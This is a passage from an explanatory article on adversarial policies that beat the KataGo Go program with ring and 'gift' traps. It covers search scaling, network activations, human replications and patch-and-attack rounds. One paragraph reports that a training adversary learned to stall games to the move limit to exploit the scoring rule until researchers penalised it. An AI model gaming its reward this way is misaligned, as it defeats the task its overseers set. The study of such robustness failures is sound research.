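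where 5,451 GPU-days is the cost of those 118.5 days and 760.8 million is the number of positions they produced. The adversary's share falls to 10.3%. The two papers don't contradict each other, since the first gave only a minimum for KataGo and so a maximum for the share.

The adversary trained on an even smaller number of games relative to KataGo, less than 2% as many, because a game against a victim that searches heavily takes a lot of compute to generate. The attack still took more than four times the 513 GPU-days that the original KataGo of 2019 had needed to overtake ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, the best open-source programs of the time.

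### How the trap got deeper

To follow how the adversary's play changed, the expert on Wang and colleagues' team reviewed five games against each of four victims at roughly every tenth of its training. Early on, before it used rings, the adversary beat weak KataGo checkpoints without any consistent strategy a person could recognise. These checkpoints seemed to misjudge liberties in many kinds of position when they didn't search.

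After about 220 million training steps, the adversary began getting KataGo to form a large group with few liberties, which it surrounded with kos and single stones in atari. The group was sometimes a ring, but usually not. KataGo often lost it by filling one of the group's last two liberties to connect two parts of it. This worked against the 2022 network without search, but almost never at 4,096 visits. KataGo could usually save the group until the move before the capture, so looking a little ahead was enough to see the danger.

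Oddly, the adversary's win rate against the weakest victim, an early 6-block checkpoint, fell during this period. This checkpoint made more defensive moves when it was ahead, including many captures of stones in atari, and some of these happened to save the large group. The expert doesn't think the checkpoint understood the positions any better. Human beginners often play the same way because they can't tell when a defence is necessary.

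From about 270 million training steps on, the adversary mostly used rings. It still struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps, and the expert thinks this was because its traps were too shallow. He measured depth by *moves-to-capture*, the number of moves between the victim's last chance to save the game and the capture of the ring. Successful attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need a depth of at least three moves. At 545 million steps, near the end of training, the adversary was setting deeper traps and beating victims that used much more search.

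The ring's shape does not depend on how much the victim searches. Tseng and colleagues mapped where the finished adversary's rings appear on the board with KataGo at 16 visits and at 4,096, and found almost no difference.

### Why search does not solve the problem

The passing trick fails against a small amount of search because the loss is only two moves away. To detect the threat to a ring, the search has to follow the fight until the capture, or at least until the value network rates the ring as lost. Before that point, the network rates each position as an easy win, which does little to direct the search there rather than elsewhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues note that the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so no fixed search depth is safe.

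KataGo loses less often when it searches more, but this alone doesn't show that it judges rings better. Wang and colleagues point out three other possible reasons. First, the adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, and this prediction gets worse the more KataGo searches. An earlier version of the adversary won every test game when it used A-MCTS-R, which simulates the victim's search, but did less well with A-MCTS-S++, which takes less compute. Second, a victim that searches a great deal may play differently from any victim the adversary trained against. Third, search may make KataGo less likely to form rings.

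To get around these problems, the researchers gave KataGo single positions instead of whole games. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and, in each, found the last position from which it could still have won. He preferred positions with a clear difference between right and wrong moves, since many others allow moves that only delay the outcome. The researchers then ran KataGo on these positions with increasing amounts of search. They did the same with six positions from other lost games, in which the capture came only three moves after the mistake.

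| Visits | Correct move found, 10 positions | Correct move found, 6 shallow positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search clearly helps here, and the adversary's ability to predict KataGo cannot affect the result because the adversary makes no moves. At 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the first ten positions, a move that only delayed the outcome in one, and a losing move in the last. In the shallow position that it still got wrong, one million visits were not enough, but 2.5 million were.

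But KataGo needs a surprising amount of search. Any competent player would see at once that the ring is in danger, yet KataGo, which is superhuman at 128 visits, fails in all six shallow positions at 5,000 visits.

These positions also came from an unfinished adversary, which had trained for 498 million steps and only against victims with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary sets deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the average moves-to-capture was 8.36, compared with 6.36 in 25 of the older version's wins at 1,600 visits. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. Six of the older version's wins had a moves-to-capture of three, but none of the finished version's had fewer than five.

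Part of this increase could be a selection effect, because only KataGo's losses were counted, and at ten million visits it escapes the shallower traps. The researchers think this effect is small, because the adversary won most of its games even at that level. But their comparison changes both the adversary and the victim's search, so we can't tell from it exactly how much the extra training contributed.

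In a final test, they took five games that the finished adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits and again found the last position from which KataGo could have won. They then gave KataGo a billion visits to choose a single move in each position, and it chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around a hundred times what is used in typical tournaments between programs, so faster hardware is unlikely to remove the weakness any time soon.

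The test covered only five positions, all from games KataGo had already lost with a thousandth of the search, so it doesn't show that a billion visits would never help. With that much search throughout the game, KataGo might avoid some of these positions.

### More search for the adversary

Against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits, less than a sixth of KataGo's number. Going beyond 600 did not help and may have hurt. These results suggest that the adversary does not win by outcalculating KataGo, since in that case more search should have made it stronger.

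The accuracy of the adversary's search matters more than the amount. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one it had built a ring or something one stone short of a ring. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it gave KataGo time to save the ring. In some of these cases, the adversary predicted that KataGo would not defend because it was simulating KataGo without search. A-MCTS-R found the right move. The adversary's poor general play and misjudgement of rings may also have contributed to the losses.

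In the other six games, KataGo captured some of the surrounding stones or connected its ring to another group before the trap closed. The expert thinks that a player far ahead would also make most of these moves, simply to finish the game safely. KataGo's wins are therefore poor evidence that it can recognise threats to a ring.

Simulating only part of the victim's search also helped in whole games. Against KataGo at 8,192 visits, an earlier version of the adversary tended to win more as it simulated more of the victim's visits, though the improvement was uneven and each setting had only 48 games. For the finished adversary, A-MCTS-R brought no gain up to 128 victim visits, the highest level practical to test, because the less compute-intensive method already did so well there.

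### KataGo's estimates during the game

KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of a game that it loses. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured this with *cross-entropy loss*, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A player who thinks a game is even has a loss of 0.69 whichever side wins. One who is 99% sure of winning has a loss of 0.01 after a win and 4.6 after a defeat. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average loss at 4,096 visits stayed high for most of the game and fell close to the level of its ordinary self-play games only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

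In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates over the same moves were less confident and changed much more slowly.

These figures show that KataGo fails to defend because it doesn't detect the danger, not because it is taking a calculated risk. This is also why its large lead doesn't protect it. A player who expects to win by a hundred points can give up a move to make a group safe and still win, but KataGo doesn't detect any need to.

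### What happens inside the network

To find where this misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's *activations*, the values its layers compute for each point on the board, in pairs of almost identical positions. One position in each pair contained a complete ring. In the other, they had broken the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or by moving a stone one space.

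Two positions from a real game differed only in the colour of one stone. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect who was ahead, which groups were alive or what the best move was. But many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. The researchers ran the networks without search, so the difference came from the networks alone.

The clearest trace of the ring was in layer 26 of the 40-block network. Changing a single stone to break the ring changed the values across the whole board in two or three of that layer's 256 channels. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable.

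The same channels stood out in a pair that the researchers had constructed by hand and, more faintly, in a pair based on one of the adversary's games, where the ring was safe from capture. As a check, the researchers changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken. The channels did not react unusually, so they don't simply respond to any small change.

The researchers also compared the 2022 network with later ones that had trained on examples of rings. On the same position, the 2022 network and the newest one differed mainly in the same channels of layer 26. Training on rings had thus changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

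This is still far from an explanation. The evidence comes from only a handful of positions, and it shows that the channels react to rings, even safe ones, not that they cause KataGo to misjudge them. The retrained networks also begin to differ from the older ones before layer 26, slightly from around layer 11 and strongly from around layers 21 and 22. The researchers say the channels in layer 26 may only be where an earlier error becomes most visible.

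The activations also don't show what the network is computing. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information travels around the ring and leads the network to count the same liberties several times. The layer 26 result is compatible with this but doesn't test it. A stronger test would be to alter those channels and see whether KataGo then evaluates the ring correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest the layer as a possible target for such interventions, but their analysis only compares activations.

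## The attack in human hands and against other Go programs

If KataGo misjudged rings because of an accident in its training, other Go programs would probably judge them correctly. Wang and colleagues tested this by running their adversary, with no further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 12% and about 1% to 8%, so the difference between the two programs could be chance.

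Of the two opponents, Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo used 80,000 rollouts, another name for playouts. With 80,000 rollouts, an earlier and weaker ELF OpenGo network had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The researchers also checked that both programs usually beat the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, where they estimate KataGo becomes superhuman.

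When the adversary played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so it often failed to predict their moves. Tony Wang, the paper's first author, later explained that predicting them properly would have taken a lot of extra programming, and he was not sure it would have helped.

### Whether a few wins matter

Wang was writing in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that explains the attack to people who don't play Go. A critic there had argued that the adversary's poor results against Leela Zero suggested a fault in one program rather than in Go programs generally.

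Wang answered with a calculation. Suppose a person won 3.5% of their games against the world's top-rated player, who then had a rating of 3,828. By the Elo formula, that person's rating would be lower by

$$400\log_{10}\frac{1-0.035}{0.035}\approx 576 \text{ points},$$

which puts them at about 3,250, still among the best 250 players in the world. Winning 3.5% of games against programs stronger than any human should take at least as much skill. Yet the adversary loses to Wang, who is a novice. He added that it had won its games against both programs by capturing rings. The critic withdrew the objection.

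Wang's argument holds up well. The adversary used KataGo as its model of the opponent both against Leela Zero and against Wang, a beginner, so its wrong predictions can't explain why it did better against Leela Zero.

The low win rates suggest that the adversary had fitted its play closely to one victim. An experienced Go player made this point in the LessWrong comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a summary of the research by the organisation FAR AI. In this player's view, current Go programs misjudge the same final positions but prefer different moves when several look almost equally good. While the adversary is building its trap, another program may happen to play a move that spoils it. The adversary has learned which of these moves KataGo tends not to play, so it leaves openings that KataGo misses but other programs sometimes take. Even after reaching a won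 position, the adversary often makes several mistakes that would let a different opponent escape.

The passing attack shows a similar effect. For much of its training, the passing adversary won more than 90% of its games against the 2022 network and checkpoint 127, both playing without search. As it continued to train against the 2022 network, its win rate against checkpoint 127 fell to about 22%.

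### The same error in separate programs

Giving programs the same position compares them more directly, because it removes any difference in how well the adversary sets up its attack. David Wu had done this before the attack existed. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a discussion on a Go forum, he recalled testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo in 2020 or 2021, when the weakness was first noticed. All of them misjudged rings, as KataGo did. He expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would consistently beat that program.

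Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties several times because of the convolutional design that all these programs share. In this design, information moves only between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count a large group's liberties is to pass running totals along its stones. A stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty of its own and pass on four to the west. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can keep going round and growing. To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Ordinary games rarely train it to do this, since Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of them contain a large ring whose safety is in doubt.

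Wu supported this by editing positions and checking KataGo's ownership predictions, which showed which groups were predicted to survive. The large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a group into a ring, and disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. When another forum member objected that this was guesswork about a black box, Wu agreed that he had not proved it. In the LessWrong comments, he said he was more than 70% confident in the general account.

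### Kellin Pelrine's games

A person who understood the trap could use it without memorising KataGo's habits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, studied the adversary's game records and then played without computer help. He is one level below the top amateur rank, according to the Financial Times.

Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that other people ran on KGS, a public Go server. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest program available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, according to FAR AI's *Human games*, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

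He also beat it after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. A top professional with a nine-stone handicap would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network was a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the 2022 network. Wang and colleagues describe one game against each program at this level, which shows that the attack can work there but not how often. At 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero.

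He followed roughly these steps:

1. Place a small group of stones where the program will surround it. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine arranged the position so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move.
2. Surround the ring from outside. The surrounding stones can be loosely placed at first.
3. Make the capture certain before the program defends.

Throughout, the player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The table gives the approximate move numbers at which four of his games reached each stage.

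| Opponent | Inner group or outline of ring in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | 38 | 141 | 227 |

The programs had plenty of time to react. In the even game against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer escape after move 189. It still had several liberties, and the program played on for nearly 50 moves. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps at move 141, and the program could easily have made its group safe or captured important white stones.

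*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives similar instructions, including some that would be bad advice against a person. The attacker should start filling the ring's liberties even if a count shows that the program would win the race to capture, because the program will probably play elsewhere. For the same reason, the attacker can ignore many of the program's threats.

### How far the attack spread

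The Financial Times reported Pelrine's wins in February 2023, and other outlets then covered them. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes Pelrine as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* states that he used another program's suggestions, but he used them only to prepare.

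Pelrine is much better at Go than most people who might try the method. The LessWrong post says readers probably couldn't do it themselves. But a member of the Go forum mentioned a 5-kyu player, well below expert level, who had reported a successful attempt about two months before the news story. This single report is unconfirmed and doesn't show how often such a player would succeed.

The experienced player who explained the low transfer rates had also watched other people use the attack. Most were less reliable than the adversary at building the ring, because they had not learned each program's habits through practice. But once they had a won position, they nearly always closed off every escape, including ones the program had shown no sign of finding. The player thought this way of playing would transfer better to other programs.

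Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team have used cyclic attacks successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. They don't give win rates for these games. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy, another Chinese program, as vulnerable to cyclic attacks. When Wang discussed Golaxy on LessWrong, his evidence was a video in which it misjudged prepared positions. He noted that this didn't prove anyone could create such a position in a game from an empty board.

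### People against the adversary

Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary with both colours and beat the passing adversary even more easily, by 253.5 points as Black and 314.5 as White. The cyclic adversary also played for a month on KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu. It again trapped ordinary Go programs and lost to novices.

These games do not show whether an adversary could learn to exploit people by training against them. The researchers trained their adversaries only against KataGo, and even when playing a human, the adversaries predicted their opponent's moves as if KataGo were playing.

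### The argument over the word "superhuman"

The claim that there are probably no superhuman Go programs makes sense if "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program. Pelrine's wins are enough to show that the versions he beat are not superhuman in this sense.

The critic on LessWrong objected to crediting a person, because a program had found the strategy using a great deal of compute. The post's author answered that chess players prepare with computers too, and nobody says the computer beat Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, if a player surprises him with a prepared opening. A player can't memorise every possible continuation, so the computer's discovery has to be an idea simple enough for the player to apply in many positions.

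The critic then imagined an attacker who could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and use it to find a winning line. The critic thought it was borderline whether the attacker would really be the one who beat Carlsen. The author did not expect Carlsen to have any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit in this way.

The author seems right that Pelrine won his own games, since he chose every move and had to adapt the plan to different positions and handicaps. The comparison with Carlsen fails in another way, because Carlsen could change his play after losing to a new idea and a frozen program cannot.

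Wu and Adam Gleave, one of the paper's authors, qualify the word "superhuman". Scientific American quotes Wu as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and Gleave says the team now uses "typically superhuman".

Their wording fits the results better than calling the programs either superhuman or not. At high search settings, even top professionals almost never beat these programs in ordinary play, and Pelrine's wins don't change that. His wins show that a program's results against players who use normal strategies don't predict how it will do against someone who knows its weakness. On a single scale of strength, Pelrine's nine-stone win would place him far above every professional in the world, which nobody believes.

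Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, quotes Stuart Russell, a co-author of the attack paper, as concluding from the games that "we've been far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". The Go results support this insofar as people had assumed that a program that wins nearly every ordinary game has no simple weakness. They are not evidence that the programs' ordinary play is weaker than people believed.

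The claim about all Go programs also depends on whether training can remove the weakness. The LessWrong post's author thought KataGo might have only one or two faults in how it evaluates groups, which some training on examples could correct. The more worrying possibility was that a new adversary would find a new fault each time someone fixed the last one. *Adversarial policies in Go* records that Pelrine later learned a different method, the *gift attack*, and beat KataGo with that too.

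## KataGo's defence: training on examples of the attack

In December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that some of its self-play games start from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat the newest network. Researchers then trained new adversaries that could, and Wu patched KataGo again. Tseng and colleagues define three standards for judging how much a defence like this has achieved.

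### Three standards of robustness

A program is *human-robust* if it never loses through a blunder that a person would have avoided. Tseng and colleagues make this precise by imagining an observer who knows everything about the game, including the opponent's plans. At any point, the observer can ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the program's moves. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

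The observer picks the moment because otherwise the person would have to know the program's weaknesses in advance or play better than it throughout. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can accidentally spoil an adversary's trap, but they lose this protection once they learn not to waste moves. The definition must also specify which opponents the program may face. Otherwise every program would fail, because one can imagine an unbeatable opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human move.

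KataGo fails even the weakest version of this test, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could save the ring by capturing the bait.

*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program $\pi$ that uses a fixed amount of compute per move, it is

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\,C(\pi_{\text{adv}}) : w(\pi_{\text{adv}},\pi)\ge 1-p\,\},$$

where $C$ is the compute needed to train an adversary and $w$ is the adversary's win rate. The adversary may not use more compute per move than $\pi$ does. A program with high robustness in this sense would force an attacker to spend nearly as much as it costs to train a rival of equal strength.

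Experiments give only an upper bound on robustness, because nobody can try every way of training an adversary. The original adversary's 97.3% win rate means that the 2022 network's robustness at the 3% level was at most about a tenth of the compute used to train it. At the 50% level, the bound is at most all of that compute, because a copy of KataGo wins half its games against KataGo. The measure is informative only about attackers who can't copy the weights, since copying them requires no training.

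The third standard, *inference-compute robustness*, is whether a program can correct its own mistakes when it searches more. Tseng and colleagues measure how quickly the program's win rate against an adversary rises with added search, and compare this with its results against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. The program fails the standard if it needs more added search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy.

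### Starting games from rings

Tseng and colleagues call Wu's defence *positional adversarial training*. Each of the new games starts from a hand-written position in which the cyclic attack is already under way, and KataGo plays both sides as usual. The result shows which side was winning at the start. Because KataGo doesn't play against the adversary, it learns to judge the positions rather than counter one opponent's habits.

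At first, only 0.08% of the self-play games started this way, because Wu wanted to preserve KataGo's strength in ordinary games. But Wu estimated that such positions arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so if the same is true of self-play, the new games made them at least 80% more common. Online players then found other arrangements that KataGo misjudged, and as Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

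The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. The true win rate could still have been as high as about 7%.

This was a good result against an adversary that was no longer being trained. Researchers have since trained four other adversaries against networks with this defence. All four adversaries used 600 visits per move.

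| Adversary | KataGo network | Training continued from | Extra GPU-days | Total cost as share of KataGo's | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 2023 | May 2023 | Original adversary | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Gift | December 2023 | Early checkpoint of the original adversary | About 1,700 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Continuous | December 2023 | Fine-tuned adversary of 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
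| Big-ring | May 2024 | Fine-tuned adversary of 2023 | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

The total cost includes everything the adversary inherited from earlier training.

Wang and colleagues trained the first of these by continuing to train their old adversary against the May 2023 network. The adversary still won by capturing rings. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be from about 7% to 33%.

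Each gain in win rate took more compute than it had against networks without the defence. The original adversary, which started from random weights, had reached a 64.6% win rate at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days. The fine-tuned adversary took more than 750 GPU-days to reach 47%, even though it could already build rings when fine-tuning began.

### The gift attack

The December 2023 network had trained on examples of the attack for a full year, more than twice as long as its predecessor from May. It also had a new design, with 18 larger blocks. Tseng and colleagues attacked it in two ways. In one attack, they went back to a checkpoint of the original adversary from before it used rings, hoping that this version would explore more widely.

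It found a way to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing. In the position below, Black (X) is KataGo, White (O) is the adversary, and Black's surrounding stones are safe.

```
    A B C D E F
3   X X X X X X
2   O O O O X X
1   . O . X . X
```

White has one eye, at A1, and cannot make a second. If White plays C1, Black plays A1 and captures the whole group. Black could therefore leave the position alone, or connect at E1 to remove any doubt. If KataGo, as Black, plays C1 instead, its stones at C1 and D1 have only one liberty, and White captures both by playing E1.

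```
    A B C D E F
3   X X X X X X
2   O O O O X X
1   . O . . O X
```

Black cannot play D1 to capture the white stone at E1, because that would restore the exact board position from before the gift, which positional superko forbids. Once White plays D1, the group has two eyes, at A1 and C1, and the stones that had been dead are now alive.

Black's only chance is to make a threat elsewhere that White has to answer. Once White answers, each player has added a stone, so recapturing no longer repeats an earlier position.

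Go players call this shape "sending two, returning one". Even without superko, the gift would gain nothing, because the recapture would only restore the first position. Under a version of superko that bans repeating a position only when the same player is to move, the recapture would be legal, because it was Black's turn in the first position and would be White's after the recapture.

Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange, because KataGo trained with superko and its network's input marks forbidden points. But D1 becomes forbidden only after White captures the two stones. When KataGo gives them away, the input does not yet mark D1, so KataGo has to foresee the ban.

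A sample game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how long the adversary can wait. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. Its first gift, on move 206, does no harm, but it keeps making them. The gift on move 344 brings a large dead group back to life, and another on move 366 decides the game.

Before learning this strategy, the adversary learned a less useful one, which was to prolong games with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit and the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued, so they began counting games that reached the limit as losses. This cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then made the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest possible normal defeat, and the stalling stopped.

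The gift adversary's win rate drops steeply when KataGo searches more, so whether KataGo counts as robust to this attack depends on the standard used. It is fairly robust in inference compute, because extra search usually prevents the blunder. But it isn't human-robust, since a person would not offer the stones. Its robustness in training compute is also poor, because an adversary trained with 6% as much compute as KataGo beat it in nine games out of ten at a superhuman level of search.

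This adversary did less well against other KataGo networks with the same 18-block design. Wu thinks it more likely that the adversary had specialised in leading one network into positions it misjudged than that only the latest networks had the weakness. When he examined older networks after the researchers reported the attack, he found that they misjudged the same positions.

### Rings again

For the other attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues continued to train the fine-tuned adversary of 2023. They started with an August 2023 network as the victim and switched to newer official networks as KataGo's training continued. They named the result the *continuous adversary*.

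This adversary still captures rings, but the stones inside the ring form nearly the same shape in every game, whereas the original adversary's rings varied. The researchers suspect that the defence worked against most other shapes, so the adversary had to specialise to win consistently.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% in 200 games, and the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. This second patch took effect faster than the first. KataGo also trained on millions of ordinary games during this time, but the continuous adversary had beaten every earlier 18-block network, and its win rate dropped just when Wu added the new positions.

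Tseng and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network, starting KataGo at 16 visits and doubling them as the adversary improved. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped, because games against heavier search were taking more and more compute. This adversary gets KataGo to form larger, longer rings than the original did.

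The new adversary also works against the December 2023 network, which predates the second patch. At 65,536 visits, the adversary wins 35% of its games, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, which had trained specifically against that network for nearly four times as long. The weakness to larger rings therefore existed before the second patch, but the continuous adversary hadn't found it.

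Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary progressed slowly because its curriculum was long and it had happened upon a narrow shape that was hard to improve. Because this kind of luck affects how much compute an attack takes, the compute used for any single attack is a poor measure of KataGo's robustness. Before the big-ring attack, one might have concluded that another successful ring attack would take about a thousand GPU-days.

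### Pelrine against the defended network

Kellin Pelrine learned all three new attacks and beat the December 2023 network with each, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But these games were much harder than the ones he had played against a KataGo bot before the defence, when he won 14 out of 15.

His gift attack worked only when KataGo used a single visit and so didn't search. He set up three dead groups that a gift could revive, and played solidly elsewhere so that KataGo would have few threats. He declined KataGo's first offer of two stones, on move 177, because KataGo had a nearby threat that would have let it recapture. The gifts on moves 193 and 215 revived two groups, and KataGo soon resigned.

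At 256 and 512 visits, he reached similar positions, but KataGo did not offer the gift. The researchers suspect that the adversary also balances the value of moves across the whole board, so that the gift looks attractive and KataGo doesn't examine its consequences closely. People find this balancing hard to learn.

The continuous attack succeeded at 512 visits, after more than 20 failures. In many of the failures, Pelrine had built and surrounded the ring, but KataGo defended it in time. He found that the last threat needed a second purpose. In the game he won, he threatened to cut off a "tail" of stones attached to the ring. This was a natural move for any player, and it also filled some of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him take the tail. On its next turn it played elsewhere, although it could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, and was far enough ahead to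 win if it had.

Pelrine won with the big-ring attack on his third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits. He aimed for a large ring and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to look further ahead to see the capture. He also let the ring have an eye, since this had helped in some earlier attacks. KataGo made that eye itself on move 142. This was an odd choice when there were still points to take elsewhere, and it suggested that KataGo had detected some danger. KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 232 by attacking one of the surrounding groups. That would have led to a seki between the group and the ring, giving KataGo enough time to capture another surrounding group.

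The games show that a person can carry out both ring attacks against a defended KataGo at a superhuman level of search. The numbers of attempts for the two attacks can't be compared directly, because Pelrine had more practice by the time he tried the second. They also don't give a win rate, since each attack has only one published success.

### How much did the defence achieve?

On a pessimistic reading, KataGo learned the examples but not the idea behind them. To a person, the continuous and big-ring attacks are versions of the same trick, with the same simple defence. KataGo learned to beat the continuous adversary in 97% of games, yet it lost most of its games to an adversary that used a larger ring. The gift attack is a further worry, because training on rings could not have been expected to prevent it.

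In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu offers an explanation for the failures on rings. Players judge whether an eye is real partly by looking at the four points diagonal to it. As a rule of thumb, if the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is false, meaning that the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in. The rule fails for some groups that form a loop, which can live with two eyes that both look false, because the loop connects the stones around them. This shape also surprises people, but they usually understand it after an explanation. Wu thinks the network applies its rules for ordinary groups to rings, and that extra examples correct this only case by case.

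The outcome of a race between two groups depends on how many liberties each has, how many they share, the size of their eyes and whether there is a ko. Three or four groups may be involved at once, so there are a great many cases. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions that it used to get wrong, but that it will still fail on some combination with a large enough ring. He calls the problem "still unsolved" from a research point of view.

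On the more favourable reading, the defence made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary won 72% of games against the 2022 network even when KataGo used ten million visits, whereas the best adversary against the May 2024 network won 56% when KataGo used 65,536, less than a hundredth as much search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work for general readers, also says that attackers need more training compute than they did against an undefended KataGo.

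The table only partly supports this. The total compute needed for a ring attack rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary to between 3,378 and 4,476 for the later ones. But KataGo's own training compute grew at a similar pace, so the attack still took around a tenth as much compute as training KataGo. An attacker who already had an earlier adversary needed only a further 293 GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network, about an eighth of the compute used for the original attack.

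The evidence fits both readings because the defence was small. KataGo's training between the last network without the defence and the December 2023 network took about 10,400 GPU-days. If games that start from rings take about as much compute as others, their share of a few tenths of a percent comes to a few tens of GPU-days, far less than any of the attacks took. The results are therefore evidence against training on a small number of hand-picked examples, but not against training on attacks in general. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training could make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical, and Tseng and colleagues later used a far larger share of adversarial games in repeated rounds of attack and defence.

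### KataGo since the last published attack

The May 2024 network was the latest of its size when Tseng and colleagues chose it. They did not test the stronger 28-block networks that were already coming out, which would have required changes to their own version of KataGo.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. In April 2026, its training site, KataGo Distributed Training, announced a stronger 40-block network that a company had helped train. In July, KataGo released its first version that supports transformers, a different kind of neural network, and in August it began using them for self-play. By mid-November, the strongest network on the site was a transformer that had trained on about 6.5 billion positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If Wu has kept the ring positions in the training mix, the new network has also trained on many more of them.

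The site's news does not mention any further patch against rings. This is only weak evidence that there hasn't been one, since the news didn't mention the 2022 and 2024 patches either. The site's ratings don't help, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which is designed to set a trap.

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks, or a test of the old adversaries against them. It is still unknown whether the big-ring adversary beats KataGo, or how much training it would take to find another that does.

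## Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Wu defended KataGo with a small number of hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried a larger and more systematic defence, *iterated adversarial training*. In each of nine rounds, the victim learns to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learns to beat the improved victim.

### How a round works

The victim starts as the 2022 KataGo network, and the adversary as the original cyclic adversary, labelled a0. In round 1, the researchers train the victim further until it resists a0, and call the result v1. They then train a0 further against v1 to get a1. In round 2, they train v1 against a1 to get v2, then a1 against v2 to get a2, and so on up to v9 and a9. They use a9 only to test v9.

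Each new victim plays 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. It plays the other 82% against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. In games against the adversary it learns only from its own moves, so these games yield about half as much data as self-play games. Self-play therefore supplies about 90% of the data:

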